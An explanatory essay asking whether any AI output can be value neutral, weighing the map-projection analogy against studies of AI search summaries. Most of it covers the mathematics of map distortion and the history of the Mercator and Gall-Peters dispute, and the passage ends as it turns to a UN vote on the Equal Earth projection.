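# Can any AI output be value neutral if every representation distorts?

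## The question and the argument behind it

Value neutrality is, roughly, freedom from judgements about what is good, important or worth a risk. Whether AI systems can produce value-neutral text became a practical question once many people began to rely on them for information. Roughly 60 percent of Americans read the AI summaries that search engines show, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026). One argument that AI text cannot be value neutral treats an AI output as a kind of map. No flat map can keep every property of the round Earth, so each mapmaker has to choose which properties to distort.

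Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, made a mock page of twelve search results about adding fluoride to tap water. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four gave background, such as how towns decide whether to fluoridate. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write two overviews of about a hundred words from those results. According to one, fluoridation reduces tooth decay by about 25 percent, schoolchildren in fluoridated areas have 2.25 fewer decayed teeth on average, and every dollar spent saves twenty. According to the other, high concentrations in childhood can leave white streaks on the enamel, excess fluoride can damage bones and joints, and a 2017 study suggested that exposure before birth could lower children's IQ scores.

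Both overviews are accurate in a limited sense, as Xu and colleagues report that neither added anything to the headlines and snippets on the page. The snippets may not all have been accurate, since the researchers debriefed participants whose materials contained factual errors. But somebody who read only one overview would have a poor idea of the debate. For instance, most of the harms on the list come from high or excessive doses, and the text includes no comparison between those doses and the amount in tap water.

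The difference affected readers' opinions. In the experiment, 2,004 American participants each saw a results page on fluoridation, raw milk, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food, with a benefits overview, a harms overview or no overview. They then rated the practice on a six-point scale. Averaged over the four topics, the rating was 3.81 after a benefits overview, 3.05 after a harms overview and 3.43 without one, although everyone saw the same twelve results. This shows that one set of sources can support two faithful summaries that leave readers with different opinions. It isn't evidence that ordinary search overviews lean one way, because the researchers had told the model which side to highlight. The same sources can also support more than two faithful summaries. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models to summarise news under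 four different instructions: be faithful, be centrist, lean left, lean right.

### Maps, language models and summaries

A map projection is a rule that assigns each point on the globe a point on a flat map. Africa has about 14 times the area of Greenland, but the two look roughly the same size on a map that uses the Mercator projection. This is a distortion, a difference between a representation and its subject in some stated property, here area. A representation is anything that stands for something else and can be right or wrong about it. Calling a map distorted in this sense is not a criticism, because a mapmaker can distort areas openly and for good reasons.

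A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. In the first stage of training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers on an enormous body of writing until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text. To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The selection usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different wording each time. After the first stage alone, a model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions, so developers train it further, partly on examples of how people respond. They also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and the user often never sees.

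A summary is a shorter text that represents a longer one or a whole collection. Writing one requires choosing what to include, the order, the wording and the length. Of all AI outputs, summaries most resemble maps, because both are small things that represent large ones. But models also translate, do arithmetic, write software and decline requests.

### The argument step by step

People who compare AI to maps rarely set out every step. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

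1. Every flat map of the Earth distorts.
2. An AI output resembles a flat map: it too represents something and cannot keep all of its properties.
3. Someone chooses which distortion to accept.
4. That choice is a value judgement, a judgement about what is good, important or worth a risk, as opposed to what is the case.
5. So no AI output is value neutral.

These premises are very different kinds of claims. Premise 1 is an undisputed mathematical result. Premise 2 is an analogy between AI outputs and maps, and its strength depends on whether AI outputs share the feature of maps that the mathematical result relies on. Premise 3 introduces a person, and premise 4 classifies what that person did. A reader could accept any of these premises and still reject the next.

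Declan Humphreys (2025) stated the comparison clearly in *AI free from bias and ideology is a fantasy*. Humphreys, who lectures in cybersecurity and ethics at the University of the Sunshine Coast, wrote the article for The Conversation that August, shortly after the US government demanded ideologically unbiased AI from its suppliers. Social Science Space republished it a month later as *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*.

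Humphreys relies on the Greenland example and the geographer Mark Monmonier to support the claim that flat maps distort, and leaves out the mathematics. He then extends the claim to other ways of organising information, such as the Dewey decimal system, which dates from 1876 and which many libraries use to shelve books. Roughly 65 of its 100 sections on religion are for Christianity and one is for Islam, because the library where the system originated had a strong focus on Christianity.

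Humphreys compares AI to maps only as an analogy. Monmonier had written that a single map is "one of an indefinitely large number of maps" that someone might make from the same data, and Humphreys says the same of a language model's response. This point is about how many alternatives exist. It is a further claim that every alternative must distort, and for AI he supports it with examples of bias and with the analogy itself.

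He argues at more length that people choose the distortions. He reports that models trained to copy human answers also come to reflect the beliefs of the people who train them, and that developers write the system prompts. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose system prompt reportedly instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. He also notes that old stereotypes in the training text can enter a model without anyone's knowledge. This example fits the premise less well, because it is not obvious that anyone chose a distortion that nobody had noticed.

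Humphreys largely assumes that the choice amounts to a value judgement. He writes at the end that organising and presenting information "is a projection of a worldview", but does not argue that making a choice implies having a worldview. The closest he comes is citing the German historian Arno Peters, who argued in the 1970s that Mercator's distortions contributed to a skewed belief in the inferiority of the global south. But Peters's complaint is about the map's influence on its viewers, which it could have even if its maker had no opinion about the global south.

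His conclusion is also milder than either title. He says that AI models are biased and that "it may not even be possible for them to be unbiased". This is about models and their tendencies, so the five-step version, which covers every output, is a stronger claim than his.

A 2026 post on The Living Library also compares AI with maps, treating map projections, the renaming of places and the arrival of generative AI in Google Earth as three contests over who has the authority to represent the world. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about neutrality without using maps. It defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that this is impossible because every point on the political spectrum, including the moderate middle, is a position, and because staying silent favours whichever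 side is already stronger.

### Four senses of "neutral"

The conclusion depends on what "neutral" means, and the word has several meanings. Political philosophers have long argued over what it means for a state to be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and their distinctions are useful here. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, starts from a simple scheme in which a state has intentions and adopts a policy, which then has effects. One can look for neutrality in the intentions, the policy or the effects. With an AI output, one can also look for it in what the output says, since an output usually consists of statements, and a statement can itself express a value judgement.

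An output is neutral in origin if nobody made a value judgement in producing it. Tree rings meet this standard because they record wet and dry years without anyone making a judgement. Things that people make meet it less easily. Patten discusses a looser standard, on which an intention is neutral if it involves no judgement about the worth of a particular way of life. A government that establishes the majority's church purely to strengthen its own authority would meet the looser standard, which Patten considers a defect of that standard. The government would not be neutral in origin, because it judged that more authority would be a good thing.

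An output is neutral in content if it states no value judgement. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and answers, "The current allocation for K-12 education is 30%". The answer only reports a figure, but they point out that a reader may still take it as an endorsement of that figure.

Neutrality in treatment means applying the same rule to every side. Patten gives the example of a public field that any group may book for the team sport of its choice. If a town has many softball players and only a handful of people who like cricket, the softball players get their games and the cricketers never have enough players for a team, though the rule is the same for both. Something similar seems to happen with AI summaries of online discussions. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment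 with 144 participants on simulated threads. Showing the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed pushed readers further towards the majority than the comments alone did, even though a percentage counts every commenter in the same way. Prose summaries made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their minds less.

Finally, an output is neutral in effect if it gives no side an advantage relative to a baseline. In the experiment on search results, the average rating was 3.43 with no overview, so an overview that left it unchanged would have been neutral in effect by that measure. Many philosophers think it is hopeless to expect states to meet this standard. Patten objects that almost no policy could meet it, and *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that John Rawls, the best-known liberal philosopher of the last century, thought it "undoubtedly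 impossible".

The choice of baseline can also determine which text looks biased. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 people read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's text and others read factually accurate text by GPT-4o. On a five-point scale where higher means more liberal, opinions averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default version. The gap is small but statistically significant, and readers of the study can't determine from it alone which text was biased.

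An output can have almost any combination of these properties. The budget figure is neutral in content but perhaps not in effect. Tree rings are neutral in origin but may not be in effect, since they can settle a dispute over a boundary tree against one neighbour. A summary that heavily praises one party is not neutral in content, but it may be neutral in effect if no reader believes it. A text that expresses no opinions can still fail on treatment. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that AI summaries of European Parliament debates left speakers out according to when they spoke, which language they used and which party they belonged to.

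Neutral treatment can also have a non-neutral origin, and this distinction matters a good deal for AI. In Patten's example, a country may stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. It treats the two neutrally, but for a partial reason. A developer who gives each party equal space out of a belief in fairness is in much the same position. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Neutrality, Political* makes the general point that a principle of neutrality based on equality or autonomy cannot require neutrality about all values, since it depends on some of them.

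### What the word "any" commits the argument to

The conclusion is that no AI output is value neutral, so a single neutral output would refute it. Slanted outputs cannot establish it, however many there are. Neither can the studies Humphreys mentions in which most language models lean left of centre, because they describe what models tend to do. Fisher and colleagues observe that a model that is neutral on average could still give a biased reply. Likewise, a model with a marked lean could still give a reply with no lean.

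The conclusion covers the fluoride overviews, but also the product of two numbers, a bus timetable converted to the 24-hour clock and an alphabetical list of surnames. Anyone who defends it as it stands has to hold that none of these is value neutral. A claim restricted to summaries of contested debates would be much harder to refute, and many people who make the comparison probably have that claim in mind.

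N has four readings, so there are four universal claims, and a counterexample to one doesn't refute the other three. An output that gives the product of two numbers contains no value judgement, so it is neutral in content. Whether it is neutral in origin depends on how much of the model's development counts as part of producing that answer. The premise that choosing a distortion is a value judgement is about how an output was produced, so it bears most directly on neutrality in origin. Extending it to content, treatment or effect would require further premises.

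## Why every flat map of the Earth must distort

One can prove the argument's first premise, that every flat map of the Earth distorts, with school trigonometry.

### A proof with a rope

Suppose a surveyor pegs one end of a rope to the ground at the North Pole, pulls the rope tight along the ground and walks the other end in a full circle around the pole. If the rope has length r and the ground is flat, the walk has length 2πr. On a sphere of radius R, the rope spans an angle of r/R radians at the centre, so its far end is R sin(r/R) from the Earth's axis and the walk has length 2πR sin(r/R). The sine of a positive angle in radians is always smaller than the angle, so this is less than 2πr however short the rope is.

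A rope from the pole to the equator would be about 10,000 km long. A flat circle with that radius would be about 62,800 km around. The real equator is about 40,000 km long, which is 2/π, or about 0.64, times the length of the flat circle.

No flat map of the Earth can keep every distance to scale. Suppose one did, with one centimetre for each 100 km. Every point on the equator is 10,000 km from the pole, so the equator on the map would be a circle with a radius of 100 cm and a circumference of about 628 cm. But the equator is 40,000 km long, so it would also have to be 400 cm long on the map, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises at any scale and for a circle of any size around any point, so even a flat map of a single country can't keep every distance to scale.

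*On the Marinus-Ptolemy and Delisle-Euler conical maps* (Miyachi, Ohshika and Papadopoulos, 2025) derives the same result from theorems about triangles in the *Spherics* of Menelaus, a Greek work of the first or second century. In a flat triangle, the line between the midpoints of two sides is exactly half as long as the third side. On a sphere, it is always more than half. For example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around the world from each other, has sides about 10,000 km long. The midpoints of the two sides that meet at the pole are about 6,700 km apart, but they would be about 5,000 km apart if the triangle were flat.

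Many books mistakenly credit the result to the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. Osserman (2004), for example, calls it Euler's theorem in *Mathematical Mapping from Mercator to the Millennium*. Miyachi and colleagues trace the mistake to a poor translation of a 1777 memoir in which Euler proved that no "perfect" map exists, without defining "perfect". Papadopoulos (2020), in *Map drawing and foliations of the sphere*, infers from the proof that Euler meant a map on which lines of latitude and longitude cross at right angles, as they do on the globe, and lengths along both kinds of line are correct. After proving this impossible, Euler looked for the best approximations. He separately studied maps that preserve angles and maps that preserve areas.

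### Gauss's theorem

The surveyor can also use the rope to measure how curved the ground is, because the walk falls further short of 2πr on a more strongly curved surface. For a short rope, the shortfall is about πKr³/3, where K is the surface's Gaussian curvature at that point. K is 1/R² everywhere on a sphere of radius R and zero everywhere on a plane.

K is usually defined by how the surface bends in the three-dimensional space around it. In 1827 Carl Friedrich Gauss proved that one can calculate K from distances within the surface alone. He called this the Theorema Egregium, Latin for "remarkable theorem". So any map that preserves distances also preserves curvature. A map that multiplies every distance by the same factor s divides the curvature by s², which cannot turn the positive curvature of a sphere into the zero curvature of a plane. Therefore no flat map of a sphere can keep all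 distances to scale.

Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube doesn't stretch it, so a small circle drawn on the sheet keeps its circumference and K stays at zero. This is why a label fits smoothly around a tin, while wrapping paper creases around a football. If the Earth were a cylinder, mapmakers could cut it open and unroll it into a map that was accurate everywhere except at the cut. A flat map can be exact if the surface it shows has the same curvature as a plane, but a sphere's curvature is different.

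The rope or the triangle is enough to show that flat maps distort. As Miyachi and colleagues point out, this doesn't require the full strength of Gauss's theorem. But the theorem is more general, and it also covers the real Earth, which is flatter at the poles than a sphere by about one part in 300.

### Angles or areas, but not both

No flat map can keep all distances to scale, but a mapmaker can choose to preserve other properties. A conformal projection keeps angles, and so the shapes of small regions. An equal-area projection keeps the relative sizes of all regions. No flat map of the Earth can be both conformal and equal-area.

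If a map stretched a very small square on the globe more from north to south than from east to west, the square would become a rectangle, and its diagonals would no longer cross at right angles. So a conformal map, which preserves angles, has to stretch by the same factor, s, in every direction at any given point. It then multiplies small areas around that point by s². On an equal-area map this multiplier has to be the same everywhere, so on a map with both properties s would be the same at every point. The map would multiply every length by one constant, which the rope proof rules out.

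People have still tried to make a world map with both properties. *Squaring the Cartographic Circle*, a post on the site Mapping as Process, describes a book by Groarke that tries to do this by treating each small place as flat and projecting it separately. The book rejects differential calculus as too "abstract", but the problem is easy to see without it. Each small piece may be nearly perfect, but pieces laid out on a table at the same scale leave gaps, and closing the gaps means stretching the pieces.

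Other properties can be combined, and *An album of map projections* (Snyder and Voxland, 1989) lists which pairs are possible. For example, an equal-area map can also show correct distances from a central point, and a conformal map can show correct directions from one. Only particular pairs of properties conflict on a flat map, and it takes a proof to find out which.

### How much a map distorts at one point

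A map's scale factor at a point, in a given direction, is its actual scale there divided by its stated scale. If the factor is 2, a short road in that direction is twice as long on the map as the stated scale implies. *Map Projections* (Snyder, 1987), a US Geological Survey manual, gives formulas for the factors along north–south and east–west lines. For rectangular world maps, these factors depend only on latitude.

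The nineteenth-century French cartographer Nicolas Auguste Tissot used an ellipse to show a map's scale in every direction at a point. A projection turns a very small circle on the globe into a very small ellipse on the map, or sometimes into another circle. Dividing half the ellipse's longest and shortest axes by the radius of the original circle gives a and b, the largest and smallest scale factors at that point. These also give the largest error in any angle there, ω, through the formula sin(ω/2) = (a − b)/(a + b). Cartographers call the ellipse Tissot's indicatrix, and often print a grid of enlarged ones across a map. The ellipses are all circles on a conformal map, and all have the same area on an equal-area map. No flat map of the Earth can have both properties, because the circles would have to be identical throughout.

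On the globe, the circle of latitude at φ degrees is shorter than the equator by a factor of cos φ, but the Mercator projection draws both at the same width, so it stretches east–west lengths by 1/cos φ. Because the projection is conformal, meaning it preserves angles, it must stretch north–south lengths by the same factor, which multiplies areas by 1/cos² φ. At 60 degrees, the latitude of Oslo, areas are four times too large relative to the equator. At 72 degrees, near the middle of Greenland, they are about 10.5 times too large, which is most of the reason Greenland looks too big compared with Africa. The poles would be infinitely far away, so no Mercator map can show them.

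The Gall–Peters projection, which Arno Peters promoted as a fairer alternative, is equal-area. Because it is a rectangle, it too stretches the high latitudes from east to west, but it squeezes them from north to south to keep their areas in proportion. Lengths in both directions are correct only at 45 degrees north and south. At the equator, north–south lengths are 1.41 times their correct value and east–west lengths are 0.71 times theirs, so small shapes are stretched two to one from north to south. At 60 degrees north and south, the two factors are swapped, and the stretch runs from east to west.

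| Latitude | Mercator: areas multiplied by | Gall–Peters: small shapes stretched by |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2 : 1 north–south |
| 30° | 1.33 | 1.5 : 1 north–south |
| 45° | 2 | no stretch |
| 60° | 4 | 2 : 1 east–west |
| 72° | 10.5 | 5.2 : 1 east–west |

By Tissot's formula, a two-to-one stretch distorts angles by up to 39 degrees. A Gall–Peters map has this stretch at the equator, so it shows a north-east road and a north-west road crossing there at 53 degrees instead of 90.

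### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows a flat map to keep one chosen property exactly. An equal-area map shows the relative sizes of Greenland and Africa with no error from the projection. Every line of constant compass direction is straight on a Mercator map, as is every shortest route on a gnomonic map, although a gnomonic map can't show a full hemisphere. Distortion is always in some stated property, so a map can have none in the property its user cares about.

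A globe also avoids distortion, because it has the same shape as the Earth. Osserman calls it an exact scale map. But Snyder observes that a globe is too small in scale for most purposes, and that one can't measure distances on it with a straight ruler.

Printing a map larger makes room for more detail but doesn't reduce its distortion. The ratio in the rope proof depends only on how far the rope reaches around the Earth, because the size of the paper cancels out. Greenland is just as large relative to Africa on a Mercator postcard as on a Mercator wall map.

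Mapping a smaller region helps. With a rope of 5 km, enough for a small town, the surveyor's walk is about 31 km long and falls short of the flat value by about 3 millimetres. The paper itself introduces far larger errors. According to Snyder, typical map paper can expand by more than one percent when the humidity rises by 60 percent. He also warns that some projections seriously distort even regions this small.

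*How faithful can a map be?*, a post on John D. Cook's website, reports the mathematician John Milnor's exact value for the least possible distortion in a flat map of a circular region. Milnor's measure compares the largest and smallest scales that a map uses between any two points. If the region has radius r, the best map's largest scale is (r/R)/sin(r/R) times its smallest, which is the inverse of the ratio from the rope proof. This is 1.57 for a hemisphere and about 1.0007 for a region the size of France, where the scales differ by less than a tenth of a percent. Apart from resized or rotated copies, only the azimuthal equidistant projection, which preserves all distances from the centre, achieves the minimum. Choosing a circular region and Milnor's criterion therefore determines which projection to use.

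Large countries are an intermediate case, where the choice of projection matters a great deal. Papadopoulos describes Euler's objections to a 1739 conformal map of the Russian Empire, which distorted Kamchatka, in the far east, by a factor of four compared with a region in the middle. Euler preferred a method that the astronomer Joseph-Nicolas Delisle had used for the same territory. Delisle drew the meridians as straight lines of the correct length and made the east–west scale correct at two latitudes, 47.5 and 62.5 degrees. Euler judged the remaining errors too small to notice between 40 and 70 degrees, where most of the empire lay. Both maps distort, as the theorem requires, but Delisle's was better as a general map of Russia.

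### Combining several errors into one score

Tissot's ellipses describe very small regions, so they miss some distortions at the scale of continents. Goldberg and Gott (2008), in *Flexion and Skewness in Map Projections of the Earth*, measure these by imagining a truck that drives straight ahead on the globe at a constant speed. On a perfect map, its image would also move in a straight line at a constant speed. If the image turns, the map has flexion, or bending. If it speeds up or slows down, the map has skewness, or lopsidedness. A Mercator map has both. The direct route from Washington State to Minnesota runs entirely through Canada, but the map makes the United States–Canada border along the 49th parallel look like the direct route. Its skewness also puts the centre of the contiguous United States, in Kansas, in the lower half of the country.

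Goldberg and Gott calculated six errors for each of 27 projections, using 30,000 random points on the globe for the local ones. The first two, the errors in shape (zero for conformal maps) and area (zero for equal-area maps), come from Tissot's ellipse. The third and fourth are flexion and skewness. The fifth is the error in distances between random pairs of points, and the sixth is the length of the cuts where the map separates neighbouring places, as most world maps do in the Pacific.

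To get a single score, they divided each of the six errors by the corresponding error of the equirectangular projection, which plots longitude across and latitude up. They then squared the results and added them. The equirectangular map therefore scores 6, and a globe would score 0. The Winkel Tripel had the lowest, and so the best, score. It is a compromise that is neither conformal nor equal-area, and National Geographic uses it for its world maps.

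In *Flat Maps that improve on the Winkel Tripel*, Gott, Goldberg and Vanderbei (2021) later presented two maps with lower scores than the Winkel Tripel. The first, the Gott–Wagner projection, is a conventional map that scores slightly lower. The second is a two-sided disc, like a gramophone record, with the northern hemisphere on the front and the southern hemisphere on the back. A route can pass over the rim from one side to the other, so the map has no cuts.

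| Squared error, relative to the equirectangular map | Shape | Area | Flexion | Skewness | Distances | Cuts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercator | 0 | 4.20 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 1 | 8.308 |
| Eckert IV (equal-area) | 1.88 | 0 | 1.37 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 1 | 5.847 |
| Winkel Tripel | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 1 | 4.563 |
| Gott–Wagner | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.14 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1 | 4.497 |
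| Double-sided disc | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.881 |

The disc still distorts, as the theorem requires. Areas at its rim are 1.57 times as large as at the centre, and some distances are wrong by 22 percent.

Among the other maps, the ranking depends on the weights. The Gott–Wagner map beats the Winkel Tripel by only 0.066, with better shapes but worse areas. If area were weighted a quarter more heavily, the Winkel Tripel would be ahead again. Even Mercator would beat the Winkel Tripel if shape counted for slightly more than five times as much, and Eckert IV would if area counted for about five and a half times as much. There is no geometric reason to prefer one set of weights. Someone comparing farmland has good reason to weight area heavily, and someone plotting winds has good reason to care about angles.

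Goldberg and Gott describe their weighting as one simple example, and add that one could disagree about how to compute the errors or whether to count the whole Earth or only the continents. The apparently equal weights also depend on dividing each error by the equirectangular map's error. Using another map would have given different weights, and using Mercator would have been impossible because its shape error is zero.

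Even the list of errors reflects an earlier opinion about which maps are good. Someone could cut the globe into very many thin strips and arrange them like the petals of a sunflower. Each strip would be almost free of distortion, so the map would score extremely well on shape, area, flexion and skewness. Goldberg and Gott consider this map obviously bad, and they count cuts partly because it then scores badly. This seems sensible, but it means they tested their score for judging maps partly against judgements they had already made.

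Some comparisons come out the same way whatever the weights are. The disc has a smaller error than the Winkel Tripel on all six measures, so no set of weights could put the Winkel Tripel ahead. In a less extreme case, Goldberg and Gott's figures show Eckert IV to be as good as Gall–Peters on area, distances and cuts, and better on shape, flexion and skewness. So flat maps aren't all equally good just because they all distort, and somebody who picks Gall–Peters over Eckert IV can't defend the choice by pointing out that Eckert IV distorts too. Similarly, Snyder and Voxland write that there may be no absolutely correct choice of projection, but "it is clearly possible to make a bad judgment".

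This superiority still depends on the list of criteria. A viewer can't see both sides of the disc at once, and a critic might count that as a seventh error. Gott and colleagues reply that nobody can see all of a globe at once either, and a globe is supposed to be the perfect map. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is to resemble the globe, but less so if the aim is to show the whole world on a classroom wall. The Lagrange projection, which is conformal like Mercator, matches it on shape and cuts and beats it on the other four measures. But none of the six measures covers compass courses, which are straight lines only on Mercator's map, so a navigator who needs them still has a good reason to use it.

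## How mapmakers choose, and what the dispute over world maps was about

Navigators were the people Gerardus Mercator had in mind when he drew his world map in 1569.

### Mercator and Gall

The Flemish cartographer Mercator used his map's Latin title to offer it for the use of sailors. A sailor could cross an ocean by holding one compass heading, but such a course is a curve on most maps. Mercator wanted it to be a straight line, so that a sailor could lay a ruler between two ports, read off the angle and steer by it. That choice left him no freedom over sizes, so his projection preserves angles and compass courses but distorts areas.

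Writers disagree about whether this was also a political choice. Verfassungsblog's *Correcting the Map, as We Must, and Yet Still* (2026) attributes the distortion to colonialism, because the map served the routes on which European empires grew. An opinion article in The National (2026) treats the enlargement of Europe as a coincidence. Both can be right, since empire helps explain why a sailor's map was worth making, but sailors didn't need Europe to look large, and the same stretching enlarges Antarctica even more.

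James Gall, a Scottish clergyman, made the opposite choice in 1855. At a scientific meeting in Glasgow he presented three projections, including the equal-area rectangle that most people now call Gall–Peters, which preserves areas but distorts shapes. He didn't present it as the one correct picture of the world, and the other two projections were not equal-area. Gall published it in 1885, in an article on the use of such projections for geographical, astronomical and scientific purposes, and it attracted little attention.

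### Arno Peters and the case for equal areas

Arno Peters (1916–2002) was a German historian and lifelong socialist. *Arno Peters and his Map Work*, from Mapping as Process, recounts that he and his first wife, Anneliese, published a table of world history in 1952 that gave each of fifty centuries the same amount of space and tried to give every part of the world equal weight. In the 1960s he began planning an atlas to go with it. He found that European atlases gave Switzerland its own double page but showed Cameroon, more than ten times larger, only on a general map of Africa.

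Peters thought world maps had the same fault. He pointed out that Europe looks twice as big as South America on Mercator's map, although Europe covers 9.7 million square kilometres and South America 17.8 million. He concluded that a fair world map had to be equal-area, and in 1972 he published one. It used Gall's projection, which Peters had probably worked out independently. The map became famous in 1980, when it appeared on the cover of a report about global inequality by a commission under Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor. Oxfam, UNESCO, UNICEF and church groups then distributed many millions of copies.

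Peters was right that Mercator's map distorts areas, though geographers had made the same complaint for decades, among them Arthur Hinks in 1912. But Peters also claimed that his own equal-area map had "absolute angle conformality" and was "totally distance-factual". Both claims were false, because no equal-area map can keep all angles and no flat map can keep all distances. Cartographers also noticed that his map shows shapes best at 45 degrees latitude, not far south of Germany, and badly near the equator, where many of the countries he wanted to help are.

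Peters also drew up a list of criteria for a good world map, and only his own map met all of them. "Fidelity of position" required north to be straight above south, and "fidelity of axis" required lines of latitude and longitude to cross at right angles. Mapping as Process calls the criteria specious. It is at least hard to see how vertical lines of longitude contribute to justice between countries, which was his reason for making the map. Johann Heinrich Lambert's equal-area map of 1772 meets both criteria too, so Peters needed other criteria to rule it out.

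His account of Mercator's map also changed. In the 1970s he acknowledged that a projection can keep angles or areas but not both, and argued that mapmakers had always chosen wrongly. By 1983 he was calling conformality, the preservation of angles, a myth, which left Mercator's map with no merit. In the same book he described his own maps as "objective" because their politics were open. The earlier position was much better, because it allowed him to make the irrefutable claim that Mercator's map was good for sailors and bad for comparing countries.

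### The cartographers' reply

Academic cartographers thought Peters was a charlatan. They objected to his false claims, his failure to credit Gall, and his accusation that their profession had clung to a Eurocentric map. In 1986 the American Cartographic Association published *Which Map Is Best*, one of several booklets meant to teach the public about projections. Arthur Robinson, who had designed a popular compromise projection, seems to have introduced the name "Gall–Peters" in that booklet.

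In 1989 and 1990, seven North American geographical organisations adopted a resolution urging publishers, the media and government agencies to stop using rectangular world maps for general purposes, including both the Mercator and Gall–Peters projections. They argued that these maps severely distort large parts of the world, get most distances and direct routes wrong, and show a round Earth with straight edges and sharp corners. They added that people who often see a badly distorted map begin to think it looks right. The North American Cartographic Information Society declined to endorse the resolution.

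The cartographers were right about Peters's mistakes, but their resolution is a strange rule for choosing maps. A rectangular border isn't a kind of distortion that anyone measures, and an oval map has edges too, while the Earth has none. They also didn't answer Peters's question about how much equal areas should matter on a map that the general public sees. They did share his assumption that familiar maps have a lasting effect on how people imagine the world.

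### Harley and Monmonier

J. B. Harley, a historian of cartography at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, questioned both sides' accounts of themselves. In "Deconstructing the Map", Harley (1989) argued that even scientific maps follow social norms and values as well as the rules of geometry. He advised starting from the premise that "cartography is seldom what cartographers say it is".

Harley applied this to Peters in a 1991 commentary on ethics, published in the North American Cartographic Information Society's *Cartographic Perspectives*. "The real issue in the Peters case is power", he wrote. Peters wanted to give more power to nations he thought maps had slighted, and cartographers were defending their authority to decide what counts as a true map. Harley added that another professional bulletin had invited the essay and then refused to publish it, because his remarks on Peters differed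 from the official position of the organisation behind the bulletin.

This may well be a fair account of the motives, but it has no bearing on whether Peters's claims were true, because people defending their authority can still be right about a map's angles.

Harley made a stronger argument, that a map can be technically sound and still have bad social consequences. He cited a study of small-scale maps of South Africa under apartheid. Almost every white town had a Black township next to it, but cartographers mapped only some of the townships and gave them less prominent symbols, so many effectively disappeared. The study attributed this more to negligence than to an intent to deceive. A different projection would not have helped, because the fault lay in what the cartographers included and how they drew it.

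Harley also quoted the geographer Duane Marble, who regarded projections as mathematical transformations and couldn't see how politics could enter into them. Marble was right about the formulas, but that doesn't rule out politics in the decision to hang one projection rather than another in every classroom.

Mark Monmonier, a geographer at Syracuse University, was more sympathetic to ordinary cartographic practice. In *How to Lie with Maps* (1991) he wrote that an accurate map has to "tell white lies" to give a useful and truthful picture. A road map, for example, would be unreadable if it drew the width of roads to scale. Harley called this special pleading. He thought cartographers excused their own distortions as white lies but called other people's distortions blunders or propaganda.

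But Monmonier didn't think one good map was always enough. His article in the same 1991 issue as Harley's commentary proposes six strategies for "confronting the traditional one-map solution", the habit of giving readers a single map. In an Associated Press report in Fortune, *UN endorses a new world map that represents Africa more accurately* (2026), he also says of Mercator that "there is no point in using it" outside navigation.

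### Web maps and Equal Earth

Software companies disagreed. Google's web map used a version of Mercator for more than a decade before the company added a globe view in 2018. Apple Maps and the online maps of Esri, a large mapping software company, still use a version of Mercator by default, according to Wisconsin Geospatial News' *UN Advocates for New World Map Projection*.

The companies had good reason to use Mercator's projection, because a web map has to work as a street map of any town. The projection keeps angles, so a square street corner looks square in both Oslo and Singapore. On a Gall–Peters map, a square city block in Singapore would look twice as tall as it is wide. Mercator's error in area is hard to notice within one town, where the scale is almost the same throughout, and becomes obvious only when someone zooms out to see the whole world. Monmonier's verdict therefore fits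 wall maps much better than phone maps, although people do use their phones to navigate.

The Equal Earth projection, the newest of the well-known equal-area maps, was a reaction to Gall–Peters. In 2017 Boston's public schools announced that they would switch to Gall–Peters maps, and news stories wrongly reported that no other projection showed countries at their true relative sizes. Esri's *New Map Projection Meets Cartographic Needs and Desires* describes how Tom Patterson, a cartographer at the US National Park Service, then looked for a more attractive equal-area map for schools and didn't find one. He designed one with Bernhard Jenny of Monash University and Bojan Šavrič of Esri, and they published it in 2018.

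Equal Earth preserves areas exactly, as Gall–Peters does, but distorts shapes less drastically. At the center of the map, on the equator, it stretches small shapes by about 1.35 to one, compared with two to one on Gall–Peters. The tradeoff is that its lines of longitude curve instead of running vertically, though the curves make the map look more like a round object.

Much of the design was a matter of taste. The three cartographers rejected projections that show the poles as points, because these leave no room for labels in the far north and south. They rejected others because the curves at the sides bulged unattractively, and they wanted an outline like Robinson's. They asked other cartographers to comment on the map's look, and Šavrič wrote its equations only after they had settled the design. In their paper they warned that equal-area maps don't suit every purpose, and that compromise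 maps such as Robinson's are still highly suitable for showing the world.

### The vote at the United Nations

Equal Earth soon gained political support. In February 2026, African Union leaders announced that the organisation had adopted it, according to *Your Map Has Been Lying About Africa Your Whole Life* (Dundas, 2026). Engineering News' *AU Assembly calls for African countries to adopt a new map projection* reports that the Union's Assembly also encouraged member countries to add it to their school curricula. Togo then took the matter to the United Nations on behalf of the African states.

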